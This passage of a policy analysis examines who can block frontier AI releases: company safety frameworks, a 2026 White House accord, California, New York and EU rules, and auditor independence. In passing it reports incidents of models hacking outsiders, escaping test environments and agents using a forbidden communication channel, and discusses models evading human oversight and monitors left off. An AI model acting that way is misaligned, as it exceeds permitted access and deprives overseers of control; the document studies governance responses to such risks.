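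In September 2025 Google DeepMind extended its safety case reviews to some large internal deployments, where a model might speed up AI research. A launch review would miss these deployments. In August 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think with extra safeguards because its tests showed that the model had reached an early warning level for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company did not name the people who approved the release.

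### Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Under Meta's 2025 framework, a leadership team decides whether to release a model. Product and research staff assess the model, with help from other specialists if necessary, and the leaders then approve it, ask for more tests or demand more safeguards. Meta promised not to release a model whose risk remained High, and to stop developing one whose risk was Critical. Both promises depend on Meta's own rating of the risk.

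Microsoft's 2025 framework assigns the decision on high-risk models to the executives in charge of AI governance or their delegates. Microsoft promised to pause if it could not reduce a risk sufficiently, and employees can report concerns anonymously. In 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's clearance. The framework's rules would have helped then only if someone had enforced them on the staff who ran Bing.

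xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, took a different approach in its August 2025 framework by setting numerical conditions for deployment. For example, its models had to lie less than half the time on a test of honesty called MASK. An outsider can check a rule like this without knowing anything about the company's internal politics, but half is a very lenient limit. The framework also planned to make individual "risk owners" responsible for particular dangers. It did not give them an explicit power to block a launch.

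The table compares the five companies on the same four questions as the military boards. It is based on Anthropic's July 2026 policy and the other companies' 2025 frameworks. "Not public" means the answer is not in the company's policy.

| Company | Whom do the reviewers report to? | What happens if they do not sign? | Who can overrule them, and on what record? | What can they see? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
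| Anthropic | Officer is an employee, and who can dismiss the officer is not public | Chief executive and officer must both approve | Not public if the two disagree, but the board and Trust receive the decision and report | Full Risk Report and staff comments |
| Google DeepMind | Company executives led the two internal councils in 2025 | General release waits if the model has reached a critical level | Not public | Safety case and response plan, with access to underlying data not public |
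| Meta | Not public | Leadership team must approve | Not public | Staff's risk assessment and any further tests the leaders request |
| Microsoft | Executives in charge of AI governance decide | Those executives or their delegates must approve high-risk models | Not public | Written assessment of capabilities and risks |
| xAI | Not public | Not public, though models must meet set test scores | Not public | Not public |

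### Should executives have the last word?

One argument for leaving the decision to executives is accountability, since a chief executive who can point to a committee's signature may feel less responsible for a release. Accountability was also Sean O'Keefe's reason for resisting an outside veto at NASA.

Executives can also act faster than a board of part-time directors, which matters if a competitor is about to release a similar model with weaker safeguards, or if defenders need a new tool to repair software before attackers find the flaws. They have daily access to the engineers who understand the model, and the evidence can confuse even specialists. In November, researchers at both METR and Anthropic were significantly uncertain about what much of the private data meant, and a trustee with a few hours to read a report would be unlikely to do better.

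The accountability argument is the weakest of the three, because a company can require both the chief executive's signature and someone else's consent, as SUBSAFE does with its program managers. Speed is a better argument, but an approval right would mostly slow decisions to release a model, and executives could still stop a dangerous one immediately on their own. Anthropic also gives outside reviewers 30 days to comment on a Risk Report, so its process already allows time for some careful reading.

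Any board will have difficulty with technical knowledge, and militaries have usually responded by giving reviewers their own engineers. The people who know a model best also have the most invested in it. Anthropic once told Congress in a letter that incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked back the letter, and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Expert judgment is therefore unavoidable for now, but the lack of settled methods also gives a hopeful executive plenty of room to interpret the evidence favorably.

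Anthropic accepts much of this reasoning in its policy, which states that it would probably be best for third parties to judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. The policy already requires the board and the Trust to consent when the company uses its competitors' behavior to justify a risk. Anthropic could extend that requirement to the first release, and the first wide internal use, of any model significantly more capable than the last. Most releases would be unaffected, and Amodei would keep the power to block releases.

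## Laws and agreements that could back an internal board

Anthropic could give its directors a vote on every major release and take it away a few months later, because it can change its policy without outside approval. Outside rules are harder to undo. OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general protect the powers of its safety committee, but they don't bind other companies.

The rules that apply more widely mostly require AI companies to have a review process and to describe it truthfully. In the United States, neither the White House accord of September 2026 nor the laws of California and New York give an internal board authority to stop a release. European rules come closer, because they require a company to hold back a model whose risk the company judges unacceptable.

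### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models got beyond their test environments.

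Each company agreed to set up four layers of controls and audits, which Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes in detail:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The company must also ensure that its models do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
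3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the staff and the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find.

The fourth layer could help a safety board considerably. OpenAI's committee depends mainly on briefings from executives, but a committee under the accord should also hear from the auditors. The controls cover training, so the committee might learn of a problem well before a launch.

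But the accord does not give the committee the power to block a release. The committee must "ensure any issues identified are remediated", which a determined committee could read as permission to hold a model until engineers have fixed it. A chief executive could reply that the company will fix the model after launch, much as the US Navy accepted ships with serious deficiencies and repaired them later. The accord sets no deadline for repairs and no procedure for settling this dispute.

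It originally had no dates at all. In early December the companies agreed to some with the administration's AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
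| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of directors meet and check whether the company is complying |

The companies are therefore due to hire auditors a month before they have to settle the standards the auditors will check. The auditors have no binding deadline to finish, and the committee meeting is only a goal.

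The arrangement is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said companies should police themselves. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The signatories acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the four layers into law. An accord that companies have already carried out would be easier to legislate than a new idea.

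### What the federal government can already do

An executive order in June 2026 invited companies to give national security agencies early access to their models most capable of cyberattacks. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch. The administration reportedly finished a voluntary framework for developers in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning policy institute.

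But that same June, the administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and forced the company to withdraw them from public access. The institute called this use of export controls unprecedented. So the government can stop a release even without an AI safety law.

Export controls are still a poor substitute for a safety board. They are meant to keep sensitive technology away from foreign adversaries, so they do not require anyone to assess whether a model is safe for its users or the company's own staff. A company also can't prepare for a decision if it doesn't know the standard.

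### California, New York and the European Union

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models sold in Europe. Its code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, but it still has to meet the Act's requirements by other means.

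| Issue | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal responsibility | Company must describe its governance practices | Largely follows California | Company must assign responsibility for managing, overseeing and checking risks |
| Company's own framework | Must publish and follow it | Must publish and follow it | Must follow it and give it to the EU's AI Office |
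| Reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Whistleblowers | Anonymous channel, and protection for staff who manage serious risks | Relies on the state's general labor law | No retaliation, and yearly notice of the company's reporting policy |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Under the Act, 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

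SB 53 lets each company choose its reviewers and their powers, but it could make an internal board's power to approve releases enforceable. If a company's framework required a committee to approve every major release, launching a model without that approval would break state law, and the attorney general could sue. The company could remove the requirement later, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

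Companies therefore have a reason to promise less in the document that the state can enforce. Critics say OpenAI and Anthropic did this in the compliance frameworks they wrote alongside their older policies. A law requiring companies to specify who can block a release, and how, would leave them less room to do so.

An early dispute over SB 53 was about how to interpret OpenAI's safety framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the framework required for models with High cyber capability. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and that it had intended those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

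As with GPT-4 Turbo in 2023, the company that wanted to release the model was also interpreting the rule, but under SB 53 a court could eventually decide who was right. A $1 million penalty would matter little to OpenAI, but a public finding that it had broken its own safety rules might matter to customers and investors.

SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed agents using a forbidden message board, as people at OpenAI did in May 2026, might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The company must update its officers and directors on internal reports at least every three months. Those updates can help them spot a pattern, but they are slow if a test needs to be stopped.

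A bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with lawmakers on amendments that removed the ban. California's governor had vetoed a bill with a similar ban in 2024. The amended New York law still creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers, and that office may build expertise that a court or an attorney general lacks.

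Under the European code, a company may proceed with developing a model, putting it on the market or using it only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it has to reduce them first, and may need to restrict or withdraw the model. The company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so the rule adds little to an internal board's authority if executives apply those criteria. But the European Commission can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it for refusing. The Commission could only begin enforcing these rules in August 2026, so there is little record of how it uses its powers.

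### Do these rules reach models used inside a company?

Most laws on products take effect when a company sells something, so they may not cover an AI system that a company uses only internally. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, reviews existing legal frameworks to see whether any might already apply to internal deployment. The answer often depends on how a law defines words such as "deploy", "use" and "put into service".

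SB 53, which California passed after that study, shows why the definitions matter. It defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a company does not have to publish the report the law requires for a new model while only its own staff use it. But a large developer's framework must cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight, and explain how the company reviews those risks before using a model extensively internally. The developer must also send state officials a summary of its assessments of those risks every three months or on another agreed schedule.

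This gives officials some view of internal models, but no right to stop one. The duty to report incidents also has gaps. A loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury. If no one is hurt, a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably count only if the model had deceived its developer to escape controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents used an unauthorized channel, but lawyers could dispute whether that was deception.

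The EU AI Act is ambiguous about models that a company uses only internally. Its duties for general-purpose models generally begin when a company places a model on the market. An explanatory passage excludes models used only for research and development before that point, but also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. If a company uses a powerful model for months to write its own software, the company and a regulator could therefore cite the same passage to support opposite views on whether the duties apply. The code partly avoids this problem because its signatories agree to assess risks during development as well.

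Stix and colleagues proposed that each company create an oversight board for internal deployment, supported by a technical team. This would fit the evidence from OpenAI better than another launch review, since the company never intended to release the main model in the Hugging Face incident. The board would need authority over who inside the company can use a model and for what, because a yes or no would often be too crude for a system that hundreds of engineers are testing.

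### Proposals to let the government refuse

Three proposals in Congress would give the federal government clearer power to stop a release. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. None had become law by December 4, 2026.

The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, is the strictest on deployment because developers could not release an advanced model until the regulator explicitly approved it. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act also includes a power to block models but sets no binding federal safety standards, which could make a refusal harder to defend in court. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they would be more likely to learn about a risky model before its launch. Most of the draft's measures would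 take 18 months to start.

Amodei's plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) would let the government block risky training, which could stop a dangerous model before anyone used it. He also suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model is used to help build the next one. That wait would be a legal limit on internal deployment, which neither California nor New York has.

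These proposals give the power to refuse to a government agency rather than a company's own board. An internal board would still benefit, because executives who expected the regulator to reject a weak safety argument would have good reason to let their own reviewers find the weaknesses first. The Navy's submarine builders have this incentive because they know auditors from headquarters will examine their records. A regulator would also need the company's evidence, and an honest internal board is probably the best source of it.

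### Who chooses the auditors?

The White House accord requires an independent auditor but doesn't define independence. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that it also sets no qualifications for auditors and no rules on conflicts of interest. Desai's firm sells AI assurance services and would gain from stricter requirements, but the criticism is sound. An AI company could hire a firm that had helped design its controls, or limit the audit to areas where it expected good results. The report would look favorable, and customers might not notice what the audit had left out.

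Desai wants auditors to disclose their business ties, explain their methods and go through an independent quality review. These measures would help, but the company would still hire and pay its own auditor. Financial auditing had the same problem, and Congress dealt with part of it in 2002, after the Enron scandal. If a company is listed on an American stock exchange, its board's audit committee, rather than its managers, must now hire, pay and oversee the outside auditor. The independent committees that the accord requires could do the same, but as written, they only have to receive the auditor's reports.

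The auditor would also need a right to publish its main findings. Anthropic did not use its veto over METR's October review, but an auditor that hopes to keep a client might write more cautiously if the client has a veto. Even a well-protected auditor can fail to review the evidence properly. QinetiQ, for example, was independent of the Nimrod program but approved reports it hadn't read.

A government tester doesn't need clients, but it can come under political pressure. The Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) tests AI models for safety. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, cites two anonymous former officials who said CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. CAISSI had also stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began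 asking why.

In October, a related Reuters report, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), cited an article in The Information about a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center about six months earlier. Much of this comes from unnamed officials, and neither report identifies a test result that the White House changed.

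Supporters of the arrangement told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and money. Its budget is only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The center also has no permanent leader. The administration hired and fired one director within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months.

But Trump has personally endorsed the companies' promises to police themselves. If CAISSI staff found that one company's controls did not work, they would be reporting this to an office with a stake in the accord's success. The industry also has political ties to the president. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. The donation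 gives outsiders a reason to want test results made public, though it is not evidence that anyone has interfered with a test.

Congress could protect the center with a law like the one for the Pentagon's test office, whose reports go directly to lawmakers. It would also need to protect the center's budget and staff, since the Pentagon's office lost much of its workforce in 2025 even though it kept its legal powers.

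### An internal audit office that reports to the board

A part-time committee of directors can't inspect a company's safety work by itself. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), by Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes an internal audit office, a permanent team that checks whether a company's controls work. The team is independent of senior management and reports to the board, usually through the audit committee.

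Schuett uses a risk management model that is common in large companies and banks. In this model, the people who build and sell a product manage its risks day to day, and risk specialists advise and challenge them. Internal auditors check both groups and tell the directors whether the system works. Schuett argues that the model would give an AI company's directors a more accurate picture of the risks, and that the auditors could also receive complaints from whistleblowers.

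At OpenAI, an audit office could have compared every large internal test with a list of the monitoring systems that were supposed to be running. It might have found before July 2026 that nobody had turned on the monitor for models' written reasoning in the cyberattack tests. This routine work suits a full-time auditor much better than a professor or retired general who meets with executives occasionally.

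The European code calls for someone, supported by an internal audit team or an equivalent, to assure the board or another suitable independent body that the company is managing its risks properly. The accord's internal team might do similar work, but the accord does not guarantee the team's independence from managers. A company could fix this by letting only the board's committee hire, pay or dismiss the head of the team.

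Auditors do not usually decide whether a product goes on sale, and they probably shouldn't, because an auditor who approved a model would later have to judge their own decision. Auditors' reports would be more useful to a committee that can refuse a release than to one that can only ask executives to reconsider. Auditors might also check paperwork and miss a bad safety argument, as British military auditors did, so an AI company's audit office would need people who can test a model themselves.

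### The cost of stricter rules

Strict rules can favor large companies because a company with billions of dollars can afford auditors, lawyers and a two-month delay, while a small competitor may run out of money. Desai warns that smaller firms might be unable to take part if assurance became too expensive. Sacks objected more harshly, calling Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies were using regulation to protect themselves from competitors.

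SB 53 largely avoids this problem by reserving its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. But revenue is a rough guide to danger, since a well-funded startup could train a very capable model before it had many customers. A threshold based on what a model can do would be fairer and safer, if someone outside the company could check the model's abilities. The government could test small developers' models for free, which would cost little compared with what they spend on training.

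Delay also has drawbacks for the public, since doctors, scientists and cyber defenders may benefit from a new model. The Pentagon's experience suggests that independent testing usually adds little cost or delay, but a weapons program lasts more than a decade, while AI companies release new models every few months. A 60-day wait is short for an aircraft program, but it could take up much of the time before an AI model's successor arrives.

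Most models don't need that wait. A minor update could go ahead after a short check by the company's own staff, as long as someone outside the launch team decides it is minor. A board could also approve limited access first, as Anthropic's executives did with Claude Mythos Preview, so that defenders could start work before the reviewers finished.
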